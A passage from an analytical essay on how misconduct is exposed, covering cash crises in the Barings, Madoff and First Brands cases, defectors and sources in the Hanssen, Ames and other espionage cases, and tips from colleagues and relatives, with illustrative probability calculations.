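But it overstates the loss on these contracts, because Leeson bought them after the earthquake, when prices were already lower. The official inquiry published a sample of his trades from 20 to 26 January, at prices between 17,810 and 18,950. If he paid 18,300 on average, the index fell only 720 points below his purchase price, and the futures lost about 21.9 billion yen, or £140 million. The average is a guess, especially for the contracts he bought in February, but any plausible figure leaves most of the £619 million he lost in 1995 unexplained.

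Much of the rest probably came from options. Leeson had sold 32,967 puts, which oblige the seller to pay the difference if the index ends below an agreed level. Most of the agreed levels were between 18,500 and 20,000. With the index at 17,580, he would have owed between 920 and 2,420 points on each put, or between £100 million and £260 million in total, before subtracting the fees he had received for selling them. He had also sold 28,034 futures contracts on Japanese government bonds, and he lost money on them because bond prices rose.

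According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, Leeson had made back his losses for the year at one point in early February. Then all his markets moved against him in the last two weeks of the month. A quarter of his eventual gross losses came on a single day.

### What came first at Barings

The Singapore exchange was the first outsider to question the payments. Eisenhammer (1995) reports that it contacted Barings on 5 January about a $100 million discrepancy in the margin for account 88888, and sent a letter on 11 January. On 8 February, exchange officials met two senior Barings people, who assured them that the bank had enough credit to meet its obligations. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), the officials later told reporters that London had sent $921 million for margin calls between the start of January and 24 February.

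By then Barings was worried too. Its securities treasurer, Tony Hawes, decided to visit Singapore on 6 February because of the money nobody could reconcile. By 17 February, a senior settlements clerk on secondment from London had worked out that Singapore held 14 billion yen less than it should have. When the clerk tried to get an explanation on 23 February, Leeson said he had to visit his wife in hospital and left the office. He fled to Kuala Lumpur that night. His colleagues found account 88888 the next day. Barings could not fund further trading and went into administration on 26 February.

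The cash demands seem more likely than reconciliation to have triggered the discovery, although the clerk's comparison of two sets of figures made Leeson run. For more than a year, London had been sending money that it could not reconcile, and the people responsible took a serious interest only when the sums became enormous. Even without the clerk, further margin calls would probably have exposed the losses within days, because funding to Singapore had reached twice the group's capital immediately before the collapse.

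Making the same comparison of figures earlier could have saved the bank. At the end of 1994 the hidden loss was £208 million, against capital of about £350 million, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thinks Barings might have survived if someone had discovered the loss then.

### The arithmetic of a Ponzi scheme

Bernard Madoff's losses were not tied to any market, so his scheme could last much longer. Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, claimed to invest clients' money in shares, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays investors who leave with money from those who join. While withdrawals exceed deposits, the time such a scheme has left is

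months left = cash ÷ (monthly withdrawals − monthly deposits).

If deposits keep up with withdrawals, the cash never runs out. Suppose a scheme has $3 billion in cash, takes in $300 million a month and pays out $350 million, so its cash will last 60 months. Then a financial crisis begins. Investors who have lost money elsewhere need cash, so withdrawals double to $700 million, and new investors become scarce, so deposits fall to $100 million. The cash will now last only five months, even though nobody has become more suspicious of the scheme.

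The 2008 crisis led Madoff's clients to withdraw more than they deposited. He kept their money in accounts at JPMorgan Chase. According to prosecutors' findings quoted by Courthouse News, the balance was about $3 billion when the bank sent a warning about him to the British authorities, apparently on 29 October. By his arrest on 11 December, it was about $234 million. The fall in the balance equals withdrawals minus deposits, so we can calculate net withdrawals without separate figures for the two.

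The accounts lost $2.77 billion in 43 days, or about $64 million a day. At that rate, $3 billion would last just over a month and a half, until the middle of December, and the $234 million left at the arrest would have lasted less than four days. Nobody could have made this calculation in October, because it uses the rate at which the money later left. The average also doesn't show whether withdrawals sped up towards the end.

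Madoff's statements to clients listed about $65 billion of fictitious holdings, according to Wikipedia's *Madoff investment scandal*. The $3 billion in cash was less than 5 per cent of that, so the accounts could be emptied without most clients asking for money.

Madoff admitted to his sons that the business was a fraud, and they alerted the authorities. A survey of who came forward might therefore classify the case as a confession or a tip from relatives. But he confessed because the money was running out, so under the initial-force rule it counts as a cash crisis. The Securities and Exchange Commission had examined his firm several times without finding the fraud.

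Some of the money drained from Madoff's scheme went to an investor that doubted him. JPMorgan had told the British authorities that Madoff's results looked too good to be true, and had asked to withdraw more than $300 million of its own money from funds that invested with him. According to World Finance's *JPMorgan and Madoff's epic Ponzi scheme*, it got out $275 million, more than was left in the accounts when he was arrested. The bank did not make its doubts public. The US prosecutor Preet Bharara later said that it had "connected the dots when it mattered to its own profit". Suspicious investors can therefore hurt a Ponzi scheme by withdrawing their money, even if they don't make their doubts public.

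### First Brands

First Brands, a US supplier of car parts, filed for bankruptcy in late September 2025. It had borrowed about $6 billion openly and also raised cash through factoring, in which a company sells its unpaid invoices to a financier at a discount. Factoring is an ordinary way to get money sooner, but a company can cheat the financier by inflating an invoice or selling the same one twice.

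Lenders were already asking questions when First Brands tried to refinance its debt in the summer of 2025, before anyone discovered missing cash. Global Trade Review's *First Brands faces investigation into double financing of receivables, inventory* cites a court declaration by Chuck Moore, the restructuring specialist who took charge of the company's reorganisation. Moore said the company paused the refinancing in August because potential lenders had asked for a quality-of-earnings report, a review of whether a company's reported profits are real and likely to last. SFNet, a trade body for lenders, adds that they also wanted more detail about the factoring. The September bankruptcy of Tricolor, a lender to car buyers with poor credit, made debt investors nervous that autumn but came too late to have prompted these requests.

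The size of the problem emerged only after the refinancing failed. SFNet's *Lender Clash Over First Brands Collateral Spotlights Off-Balance Sheet Risks* (2025) reports that First Brands' advisers found more than $3 billion of liabilities from factoring and similar arrangements, on top of the known loans. The company's independent directors began investigating whether it had sold invoices more than once. About $2.3 billion appeared to have vanished, according to the International Factoring Association's *First Brands Bankruptcy Sparks Federal Probe into Suspected Factoring Fraud*.

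The company has since sued its founder, Patrick James. According to Fortune (2025), the company alleges in the suit that it sold a financier invoices that had been inflated, some by as much as $12,000 or $15,000. One was originally for only $179.84. These allegations don't establish who knew what.

The bankruptcy examiner concluded that First Brands had come to depend increasingly on cash from fraudulent factoring. Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud* reports that some of the arrangements cost 20 to 30 per cent, a rate the examiner called "extraordinarily high". If a company paid 25 per cent a year and borrowed more to cover the cost, its debt would double in about three years. The financiers typically never saw the underlying invoices, so they missed a check that might have exposed the problem directly.

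A lender's question therefore triggered the exposure, but it mattered because First Brands needed cash. One investor told ION Analytics that the numbers had always been "too good to be true", and institutions had kept buying the company's debt anyway because it paid well. Investors who already hold a loan can live with such doubts for years, but a company that needs new money has to satisfy people who can refuse. First Brands needed more money in 2025 partly because tariffs had raised the cost of its imports by almost $100 million between April and August, according to Moore. That was a strain, though small compared with what the company owed.

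### Why the loss is largest at the end

When a scheme ends only because the money has run out, the offender has already used up everything they could get hold of. At Barings, that was more than the bank's capital. Madoff's customers lost $17.5 billion in principal, according to Financial Advisor, and a court-appointed trustee was still recovering it in 2026.

Trying to win back losses makes this worse. Suppose a trader bets £1 million on the toss of a coin, doubles the stake after each loss, and stops after the first win or when he can't fund an eighth bet. He makes £1 million unless he loses seven times in a row, which has a 1 in 128 chance of happening and would lose him £127 million. On average, 127 of every 128 such traders would finish with a small profit and no cash crisis to expose them. Leeson didn't follow this pattern exactly, but he more than doubled his Nikkei futures between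 27 January and 22 February, and in early February he briefly looked as if he might get away with it. The cases that become known through a cash crisis are therefore a poor guide to how common this kind of trading is.

The date of exposure depends on events that have little to do with the offender. An earthquake moved the Nikkei, and a worldwide banking crisis led Madoff's investors to ask for their money back. The exchange could demand margin from Leeson without suspecting him. This way of discovering misconduct is unusually robust because offenders can't reduce the amount owed by charming or misleading their superiors. But because it depends on outside events, it offers no protection in good times, when markets rise and investors leave their money in place.

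Existing counts probably understate how often a cash crisis precedes the discovery of misconduct. The fraud examiners' survey has no category for cash crises, and a case that began with one can easily be classified by who first reported it, as Madoff's might be. Dyck and colleagues have the closest category, but it combines financial crises with changes of managers.

### Misconduct that needs no cash

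A cash crisis can expose misconduct only if the misconduct requires someone to pay out more and more money. Much ordinary theft does not, and a large employer can absorb the typical loss without noticing. An employee who steals a fixed amount each month and never has to repay it can continue for as long as the business earns enough to cover the loss.

Market shocks and cash crises are even less likely to expose most espionage. A spy who copies documents leaves the originals in place, so outsiders have no shortage to notice. The foreign service pays the spy, whereas Leeson needed cash to meet margin calls. A falling market does not force the spy to take greater risks or lead anyone to demand the secrets back. Unexplained wealth can make an attentive colleague or investigator suspicious, but a spy who takes no money or spends it carefully avoids that too.

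## Defectors and sources inside the other side

Espionage leaves no gap in the accounts, but it too has a counterparty, the foreign service that receives the secrets. The service keeps a file on the spy because its officers have to judge whether the material is genuine, decide what to pay and arrange the next delivery. The spy cannot alter the file, and his good work at home does not affect it. A defector from the service can therefore expose him, as can an officer who stays in his post and sells what he knows. Such sources exposed about half of the arrested spies described in *Be Aware*.

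Spies know that a source inside the other side can expose them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked on Soviet counterintelligence, spied for Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001. When he offered his services to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in October 1985, he named three of its officers who had secretly helped the United States. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, he betrayed them expressly to make himself safer. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had already given the KGB the same names that June. The Soviet authorities imprisoned one and executed the other two.

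Hanssen also hid his identity from the KGB. He called himself "Ramon", left documents at hidden sites in parks near Washington, and refused to meet his handlers. In a late letter he described this anonymity as "my best protection against betrayal by someone like me".

### The file on Robert Hanssen

Hanssen withheld his name, but the file could still expose him. In his first letter, he warned the KGB that few people held the clearances needed to see everything he was sending, and that the documents "as a collection" pointed to him.

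The FBI had a programme for buying information from disgruntled Russian intelligence officers, one of whom had access to the file on Hanssen. In an interview published by LAist, the historian Thomas Boghardt says the file cost $7 million, more than ten times what the Russians had paid Hanssen in cash and diamonds.

The file didn't name Hanssen, but it contained a recording of a phone call between him and a KGB officer in August 1986 and, according to EBSCO, a list of the 6,000 pages he had handed over. Two FBI analysts who had worked closely with him for at least five years recognised his voice. The FBI also obtained a plastic rubbish bag he had used to wrap a delivery, which had two of his fingerprints on it. Time's *The FBI Spy* puts the bag first, then the tape and finally the complete file, whereas in CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* the investigators hear the tape after the file has arrived.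 The order doesn't affect how the case is classified, since all of this evidence came from the Russian side.

Investigators could then compare the spy's dealings with the KGB to what they knew about Hanssen's life and career. The FBI's affidavit lists many matches, including these.

| The spy's dealings with the KGB | Hanssen's life and career |
| --- | --- |
| He posted his first letter in Prince George's County, Maryland, around 1 October 1985 | Hanssen had just moved to the New York office but was in Washington that day, and the county lies between the two cities |
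| He was inactive from November 1985 to June 1986 and from August 1986 to August 1987 | Hanssen was working in New York in both periods |
| In February 1988 he said he could read the file on a Soviet defector because of a special project | Hanssen was reading that file to prepare for interviews with the defector |
| In May 1990 he said a promotion would mean more travel | Hanssen moved to a job inspecting FBI field offices |
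| In December 1991 he mentioned a rise in salary and a new group | Hanssen was about to head a new unit |
| He chose Nottoway Park in Virginia as his first drop site | Hanssen lived less than five minutes' walk away |

Some of these matches are weak on their own, since many government employees live in that part of Virginia. The dates of his postings are much stronger evidence, because they would have had to match by chance for six years. Agents also found several of the spy's letters on a memory card in Hanssen's briefcase. The Los Angeles Times article *Diamonds Are a Spy's Best Friend* notes that some of these letters were also in the Russian file, so the Russians are very unlikely to have invented the file to frame him.

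The FBI had missed an earlier clue from the other side. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) describes how Hanssen approached an officer of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, in a garage in July 1993. Hanssen said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB as Ramon Garcia. The officer refused his package, and the Russians made a formal protest, apparently believing that the US government had staged the approach. The FBI investigated but did not identify Hanssen, who followed the investigation on the bureau's computer system.

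In the spring of 1999 he used the same system to discover that the FBI was looking for a Russian spy. He was the spy, but the FBI suspected a CIA officer, whose name he found within a day. Being able to follow the investigation didn't let him stop a Russian from selling the file. The FBI arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before he had to retire and more than 21 years after he first sold secrets.

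### The CIA officer the FBI suspected

The suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer whose work had led to Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying for Moscow. Someone warned the Russians about the Bloch investigation, and it collapsed. The Los Angeles Times' *Brian Kelley dies at 68; veteran counterspy broke Russian code* (2011) reports Kelley's explanation that he came under suspicion because only about seven people at the CIA had known of the case, and the investigators "eliminated everybody but me".

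Elimination works only if the list of suspects is complete, and this one left out the FBI, where Hanssen, the actual leak, worked. If ten people there had also known about Bloch, clearing the other six CIA officers would still have left eleven candidates. With nothing else to separate them, the chance that Kelley was the leak would have been 1 in 11. The bureau would have struggled to draw up a full list because it kept poor track of its secrets. An FBI task force that looked into the arrest of two Soviet sources in 1986 couldn't determine who in the bureau had known about them.

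Once the FBI had settled on Kelley, it treated evidence of his innocence as evidence of his skill as a spy. He passed a polygraph, and the investigators concluded that he could beat the test. An FBI agent posing as a Russian came to his door and offered to get him out of the country. Kelley reported the visit the next morning, and the investigators concluded that he had seen through the trick. But passing a test is evidence of guilt only if a spy is more likely to pass than an innocent person. If either result would have confirmed the investigators' suspicion, they learned nothing from the test.

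Investigators also found a hand-drawn map of Nottoway Park in Kelley's house and thought it showed where he left documents, but it showed his jogging route. Kelley lived a tenth of a mile from the park, and Hanssen had lived even closer.

David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the available information kept pointing to the CIA. The Inspector General agreed that the first choice of suspect was understandable, but found that the FBI had never opened even a preliminary inquiry into one of its own employees in this search. Thomas Kimmel, a senior FBI agent, had urged his superiors to look inside the bureau in February 1999. The Russians had shown surprisingly little interest in what Earl Pitts, an FBI agent they were paying, could have told them, and Kimmel inferred that they had somebody better placed. Kimmel says he was told that the FBI was 99.9 per cent sure it had no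 spy.

About 25 people worked on the case, and eight of them believed Kelley. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report presenting him as a major spy, even though several senior managers doubted it. The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011* reports that the CIA suspended him for 21 months and that investigators told his daughter, who also worked at the CIA, that her father was a spy.

The FBI bought the Russian file to complete its case against Kelley. When investigators played the tape and heard a voice they didn't know, some argued that Kelley must have used an intermediary. Then someone recognised the voice as Hanssen's. The source exposed Hanssen as the spy and cleared Kelley, an innocent man whom the FBI's own analysis had only made look guiltier.

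### Chin, Pelton, Philby and Rocha

Larry Wu-Tai Chin and Ronald Pelton were both arrested in November 1985 after information from defectors. Chin, a CIA translator, had passed secrets to China for about 30 years and received a medal when he retired. He was exposed by Yu Qiangsheng, an official of China's Ministry of State Security. Yu reportedly couldn't name the spy at first, but knew about a trip the spy had made to Beijing, which the FBI could compare with travel records. Some accounts date Yu's first reports to several years before he defected in 1985, which would mean he was still working inside the ministry when he made them. A jury convicted Chin in February 1986, and he killed himself in jail soon afterwards.

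Pelton had left the National Security Agency in 1979, short of money, and phoned the Soviet embassy in Washington a few months later. The FBI recorded the call but couldn't identify him. In August 1985 Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer, defected and described a former employee of the agency who had sold its secrets. The FBI then knew whom to ask, and Pelton's former colleagues recognised his voice on the tape. The FBI's routine monitoring of the embassy had collected the decisive evidence more than five years earlier, but the FBI could not use it without Yurchenko's description.

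Kim Philby, a senior officer of the British intelligence service MI6 who spied for the Soviet Union, escaped exposure despite several defections. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet official in Istanbul, offered to identify Soviet agents in London, including one who ran a counterintelligence section. MI6 gave the case to Philby, who warned Moscow, and the Soviets took Volkov home before he could talk. Philby had to leave MI6 in 1951 after two friends and fellow spies, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to Moscow, but the government publicly cleared him in 1955.

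Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, revived the suspicion of Philby. In 1962 Flora Solomon, an old friend of Philby's, reported that he had told her in the 1930s about secret work for the communists. An MI6 colleague confronted him in Beirut in January 1963, and Philby made a partial confession and fled to the Soviet Union. It is hard to name a single trigger. Defectors kept him under suspicion, but none had provided evidence strong enough to confront him with, and Solomon's report was a tip from a friend.

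The most prominent recent case is Victor Manuel Rocha, a former US ambassador to Bolivia whom the FBI arrested in December 2023. The court papers state only that the FBI had received information that he was a Cuban agent. In November 2022 an undercover agent posing as a Cuban intelligence officer contacted Rocha, who spoke proudly of his decades of work for Cuba. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

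The public record therefore shows how the FBI proved the case but not who triggered it. Félix Rodríguez, a former CIA operative, has since said that a Cuban defector warned him about Rocha in 2006. He passed the warning to the CIA, but he and the agency took it for an attempt to smear a known anti-communist. If his account is right, Rocha's reputation protected him for another 16 years, even after a source from the other side had warned about him.

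### Aldrich Ames, a partial exception

Ames was head of the CIA's Soviet counterintelligence branch when he began selling secrets in April 1985. By his own account, on 13 June he handed over the names of virtually every Soviet agent he knew of. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, We Still Don’t Truly Know Who Betrayed These Spies*, the KGB rounded up all of the CIA's agents in the Soviet Union that autumn, and ten of them were executed.

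Nobody came forward, but the CIA lost so many agents so suddenly in these arrests that it knew something was badly wrong. By acting on the information Ames had sold it, the KGB put him at risk. If it had left some of the agents in place for a few years, the CIA would have had much less to explain.

It still took until 1994 to catch Ames. The CIA could attribute some of the losses to Edward Lee Howard, an officer it had dismissed, who escaped FBI surveillance in September 1985 and fled to Moscow. But Howard hadn't known about all the agents it lost, and in October 1986 the CIA set up a small unit to look for the cause. The FBI was losing sources too, but the two agencies didn't form a joint team until 1991. Meanwhile, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how Ames bought a Jaguar and paid $540,000 in cash for a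 house on a salary of less than $70,000. The committee blamed "gross negligence" at the CIA, according to The Moscow Times' *Ames Case*.

The breakthrough in the Aldrich Ames case came in August 1992, when investigators compared the dates of his bank deposits with the dates of his meetings with Soviet officials. The CIA had authorised Ames to meet one of these officials from 1984 onwards, to assess the man as a possible source, so the meetings looked innocent. The bank records showed that money tended to arrive soon after them.

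An invented example shows why this is strong evidence. Suppose an employee meets Soviet officials on 12 days in a year and makes ten large cash deposits. The day of each meeting and the two days after it add up to 36 days, or a tenth of the year. If the deposits had nothing to do with the meetings, about one of the ten should fall in those periods. The chance that at least eight would do so is

45 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9² + 10 × 0.1⁹ × 0.9 + 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000037,

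or about 1 in 2.7 million. Even if investigators checked 40 innocent people in this way, the chance of finding such a pattern in any of them would be only about 1 in 67,000.

This was a record check on a suspect, and it needed no help from Moscow. It worked only because he met Soviet officials in person and the CIA knew the dates. Hanssen avoided meetings, so he would have left no such dates to compare with his deposits.

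The match didn't settle the matter at once. The joint team's report of March 1993 stated that the KGB had a spy inside the CIA, but listed Ames among 40 employees with access to the lost operations. The FBI then began to watch him closely. It searched his office and found 144 classified documents unrelated to his work. It also found more than $1.3 million that he couldn't have earned, and arrested him on 21 February 1994.

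People still dispute whether a Russian source helped expose Ames. The official accounts emphasise the analysis, while some later writers claim that a Russian officer's information pointed the FBI to him in 1993. The idea that the source alone exposed him is hard to reconcile with the bank match of August 1992, but it seems quite plausible that a source helped. Something made the FBI concentrate on one of the 40 names soon after the report, and it could have been the deposits, a source or both. The Senate committee published its assessment less than nine months after the arrest, when any such source might still have been working in Moscow, so it could hardly have given him credit.

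### When sources are wrong or planted

Golitsyn helped revive the case against Philby, but his warnings also contributed to a disastrous search for KGB agents inside the CIA. James Angleton, the head of counterintelligence, became convinced that some of his colleagues worked for the KGB. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the FBI Spent Decades Hunting for a Soviet Spy*, his hunt paralysed the CIA's Soviet operations and damaged or ended the careers of as many as 50 loyal officers between 1961 and 1974. Golitsyn also claimed that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. When Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, defected in 1964, the CIA confined him for more than three years before deciding he was genuine.

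The suspicion had some basis, because the KGB did send people who only pretended to offer their services. Ames says the first names he gave the Soviets, in April 1985, were of two or three such impostors. Even a genuine defector can be a risk. Yurchenko returned to the Soviet Union in November 1985, three months after he arrived, and could report whatever he had learned from the Americans who questioned him. The Inspector General's review of the Hanssen case recommended that the FBI limit what it tells defectors about current investigations and put more effort into recruiting hostile intelligence officers who are likely to know about spies in American agencies.

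The FBI also searched for a mole, after Aleksei Kulak, a KGB officer working under cover at the United Nations, claimed that the KGB had an agent inside the bureau. Wise's *The inside man* describes how Kulak walked into the FBI's New York office in 1962 and volunteered as a spy. The search lasted for decades and cast suspicion on hundreds of agents, but the FBI never publicly identified a culprit.

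The losses of 1985 left a similar puzzle. Three Soviet officers who worked for the West had fallen under suspicion by May of that year, weeks before Ames says he named them, and neither Howard nor Hanssen had access to all the identities that the KGB learned. Ames, who drank heavily before his meetings, may have got the date wrong, or there may have been a fourth spy. The Intercept (2022) reported growing evidence for a fourth spy, and a book that year named a retired CIA officer. Sulick, Webb and Kelton (2023), three former counterintelligence chiefs, rejected the accusation as lacking credible facts. Ames's memory of the date seems too unreliable for a gap of a few weeks to justify accusing anyone.

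Who gets exposed also depends on luck, because defectors leave for their own reasons. The FBI could offer money for files, but it couldn't ensure that the person with the right file would want to sell it.

### Banks and trading partners in fraud

In fraud, a bank, an exchange or a customer usually holds the kind of revealing records that a foreign intelligence service holds in espionage. JPMorgan knew how much cash Madoff had, and the customers of First Brands knew how much they owed on the invoices it had sold. Unlike the KGB, these counterparties generally have no reason to hide their records from someone entitled to ask. An auditor can often get a bank balance by writing to the bank, whereas the FBI had to pay a Russian source $7 million for Hanssen's file.

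Banks' answers to this question helped expose two large European frauds. In December 2003 Bank of America stated that a document showing about €3.95 billion in an account of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, was a forgery. In June 2020 two banks in the Philippines denied holding any of the €1.9 billion that Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have there. Parmalat was already struggling to pay its debts, and journalists had been questioning Wirecard's accounts for years. The banks' answers therefore didn't trigger either collapse, but they gave proof that the companies couldn't explain away.

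Anyone who asked the banks directly could have had the information much earlier. Fraudsters get around this check by answering in the counterparty's place, with a forged confirmation or a false address. The person checking therefore has to find the bank's contact details independently and receive the reply directly from the bank.

This fails when the counterparty is part of the scheme. A supplier who pays bribes to a purchasing manager will confirm every inflated invoice. The fraud then comes to light only if someone on the supplier's side decides to talk, much as a defector does.

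## Tips from colleagues, relatives and employees

People close to an offender can also expose misconduct, usually without having to look for evidence. In the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds. Employees provided 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and vendors 11 per cent. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24 per cent of the frauds, while internal audit exposed 15 per cent.

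Dyck and colleagues explain this by how much more easily employees can get the information. Employees come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, whereas a short seller or a government lawyer has to search for it among thousands of honest companies. At Northeast Utilities, for example, an employee can run into misconduct by managers while trying to maintain safety standards.

The economists tested this on the 152 frauds that someone other than management or the board exposed. For each fraud, they listed ten kinds of people who might have come forward and estimated what made some kinds more likely to do so. Access to inside information raised the chance of coming forward by 15 percentage points. The effect disappeared when they gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, perhaps because outsiders are willing to search when the stakes are high. The test is crude because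 it treats only employees and auditors as having inside access.

Having the information is only the start. Someone has to notice the misconduct, decide to report it, reach a person who can act, and convince that person. If each step has an even chance of success, a single observer exposes the offender only one time in 16. With 16 observers who act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

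1 − (15/16)¹⁶ ≈ 0.64.

However, observers are rarely independent. At Enron, most people who knew about the Raptors assumed some accounting rule allowed them, so more observers like these would have helped little.

### The currency options desk at National Australia Bank

Junior staff exposed the losses on National Australia Bank's currency options desk in January 2004. Four traders had been hiding losses behind false trades, and the profits they reported had earned them bonuses. The bank valued its positions at eight in the morning, about an hour before the back office began checking trades. The traders could therefore enter a false trade before the valuation and correct it before the checks began. In October 2003 the back office stopped checking options traded between the bank's own desks, and the traders began to invent those too.

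Colleagues on the desk worked closely enough with the traders to see that the desk's results did not fit its real positions. Several junior employees, including a young trader named Dennis Gentilin, raised the alarm. The bank announced a loss of A$180 million on 13 January and had doubled the figure by the end of the month.

The report worked quickly partly because it was easy to check. The false trades were in the bank's own system and had no counterparties, so managers did not have to decide whether they trusted a junior employee more than a successful trader. But the report came late, after the traders had been hiding smaller losses for more than two years. Most of the damage dated from the last few months.

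Offenders often show signs that their colleagues could notice. According to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 84 per cent of fraudsters displayed at least one behavioural warning sign. That figure is less useful than it sounds, because the examiners filled in the survey after they knew who was guilty. Without knowing what share of honest employees show the same signs, nobody can tell how many innocent people a search for those signs would pick out.

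Having more people in on a fraud doesn't seem to make it much easier to detect either. The median loss was $324,000 when three or more people took part, against $55,000 for a lone offender. Large frauds may need more people, but accomplices also have good reasons to keep quiet.

Friends of a spy will usually not see the most obvious sign of espionage, sudden unexplained wealth. Taylor and Snow found that money was the primary motive in 55 per cent of their 139 cases, yet they could identify only 11 spies who had received more than $100,000. Many of the others were caught before they received anything, though some payments remain unknown.

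### John Walker's family

John Walker was a US Navy communications specialist who began selling the settings of the navy's cipher machines to the Soviet Union in 1967. His work gave his superiors no reason to suspect him, and a navy appraisal in the early 1970s described him as intensely loyal. After he retired in 1976, he continued spying through a friend, Jerry Whitworth, and later through his brother Arthur and his son Michael, all of whom had access to military secrets.

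His wife Barbara found out within about a year of his first sale but did not report him until November 1984, about 16 years later and eight years after their divorce. She had been afraid of him and of what an arrest would do to their children. She later said she would not have called the FBI if she had known that Michael was one of the spies.

Their daughter Laura also knew, because Walker had tried to recruit her while she was in the army. She said her estranged husband threatened to expose her father if she fought for custody of their son, which gave her a reason to keep quiet. The people with the best evidence against Walker were therefore among those with the most to lose by reporting him.

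Barbara Walker's report also nearly failed. She had been drinking when an FBI agent in Massachusetts interviewed her, and the local office filed her story without acting on it. It took about three months to reach the office in Norfolk, Virginia, where John Walker lived. Agents there took it seriously, and Laura confirmed it. They tapped his telephone, followed him to a drop site in Maryland and arrested him on 20 May 1985.

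Whitworth had come close to exposing the ring earlier. In May 1984 he began writing anonymous letters to the FBI in San Francisco, signed "RUS", offering information about a spy ring in return for immunity. The bureau replied through newspaper advertisements, but he lost his nerve and stopped writing. The FBI identified him only after Walker's arrest. Anonymity made it safer for Whitworth to write, but it also kept the FBI from following up with him when he changed his mind.

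### Theranos

Employees at Theranos noticed the problem and reported it within months, but struggled to find anyone who would act. The Californian company claimed that it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood, and investors valued it at about $9 billion. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, both recent graduates, joined in 2013. They saw that the company's own device gave unreliable results and often failed quality checks, and that staff discarded readings that didn't fit.

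Shultz wrote to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, in April 2014. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sent a scornful reply, and Shultz resigned. His grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the company's board and believed Holmes. Tyler Shultz had also written to New York's health department under a false name. An official told him that the practice he described was a form of cheating, but the complaint did not stop the company. Cheung also raised her concerns inside the company and left.

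The company's leaders had the power to fix the problem and were also responsible for it. The directors could have overruled them but depended on them for information. When a young employee in such a company complains through the proper channels, the complaint in effect goes to the people responsible for the problem. Much the same thing happened at Wirecard, where a whistleblower inside the company eventually turned to the press.

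The misconduct at Theranos began to come to light in 2015, after a pathologist who wrote a blog shared his doubts about the company with John Carreyrou, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. The tip led Carreyrou to a former director of the Theranos laboratory, and Shultz and Cheung then became sources too. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories, and the agency inspected the company that month. Carreyrou's first article appeared in October, and the following January the inspectors reported that problems in the laboratory put patients in immediate danger. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

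By the initial-force rule, the trigger was a tip to a journalist, which came from neither Shultz nor Cheung. Their evidence was still important because Carreyrou needed several people who had seen the laboratory from the inside. Cheung's letter was also specific enough for inspectors to check its claims without first deciding whether to trust her.

### Ana Montes

In the Montes case, a correct report failed because the evidence was too weak. The Defense Department's Inspector General reviewed the case in 2005 and found that Cuba had recruited her before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She became its leading analyst on Cuba, won awards and passed a polygraph in 1994.

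In February 1996 Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes belonging to a Miami exile group. The day before, at a meeting Montes had helped to arrange, a retired American admiral had told US officials that the Cubans had raised the possibility of such an attack. This allowed Cuba to claim it had given a warning. A colleague found the timing suspicious and went to Scott Carmichael, a counterintelligence investigator at the agency. Carmichael interviewed Montes that autumn, but she admitted nothing and he had no evidence against her, so he closed the matter.

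Four years later, Carmichael learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, and he remembered Montes. The few details the bureau had, including a visit to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, matched her records. The FBI was sceptical at first, but it put her under surveillance, secretly searched her flat and found messages from her Cuban handlers on her laptop. It arrested her on 21 September 2001.

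The decision to close the case in 1996 was easier to defend than it looks. Taylor and Snow put the share of people with access to secrets who ever commit treason at less than 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000. Suppose an agency has 100,000 employees, one of whom is a spy. Colleagues have an even chance of reporting the spy, and they also wrongly report one innocent employee in 1,000, about 100 people. The chance that a reported person is the spy is then

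0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 100) ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. An investigator who closes every such case after an interview will almost always be right.

Now suppose the FBI has a description that fits the spy and, by chance, one innocent employee in 1,000. On its own, this is also weak evidence, because it fits about 100 innocent people. But only 0.1 of the 100 employees whom colleagues wrongly reported would be expected to match it as well. For someone who is both reported and matches the description, the chance of guilt is

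0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two kinds of error are unrelated. But it explains why the 1996 report was worth keeping even though it had led nowhere. The exposure began with the FBI's own lead, not with the report. Later accounts trace that lead to intercepted Cuban communications, so the case probably belongs with those in which information from the other side came first. The colleague's suspicion helped Carmichael identify the suspect.

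Her family, by contrast, had noticed nothing, although her brother and sister both worked for the FBI and her sister had helped the bureau with a case against Cuban spies in Miami. Montes spied out of conviction and took almost no money. Taylor and Snow wrote in 1997 that ideology had almost disappeared as a motive, with only six cases since 1980. Investigators might have used such data to decide whom to look for, but it did not include Montes, who had been spying for about 12 years by then.

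### What whistleblowers pay

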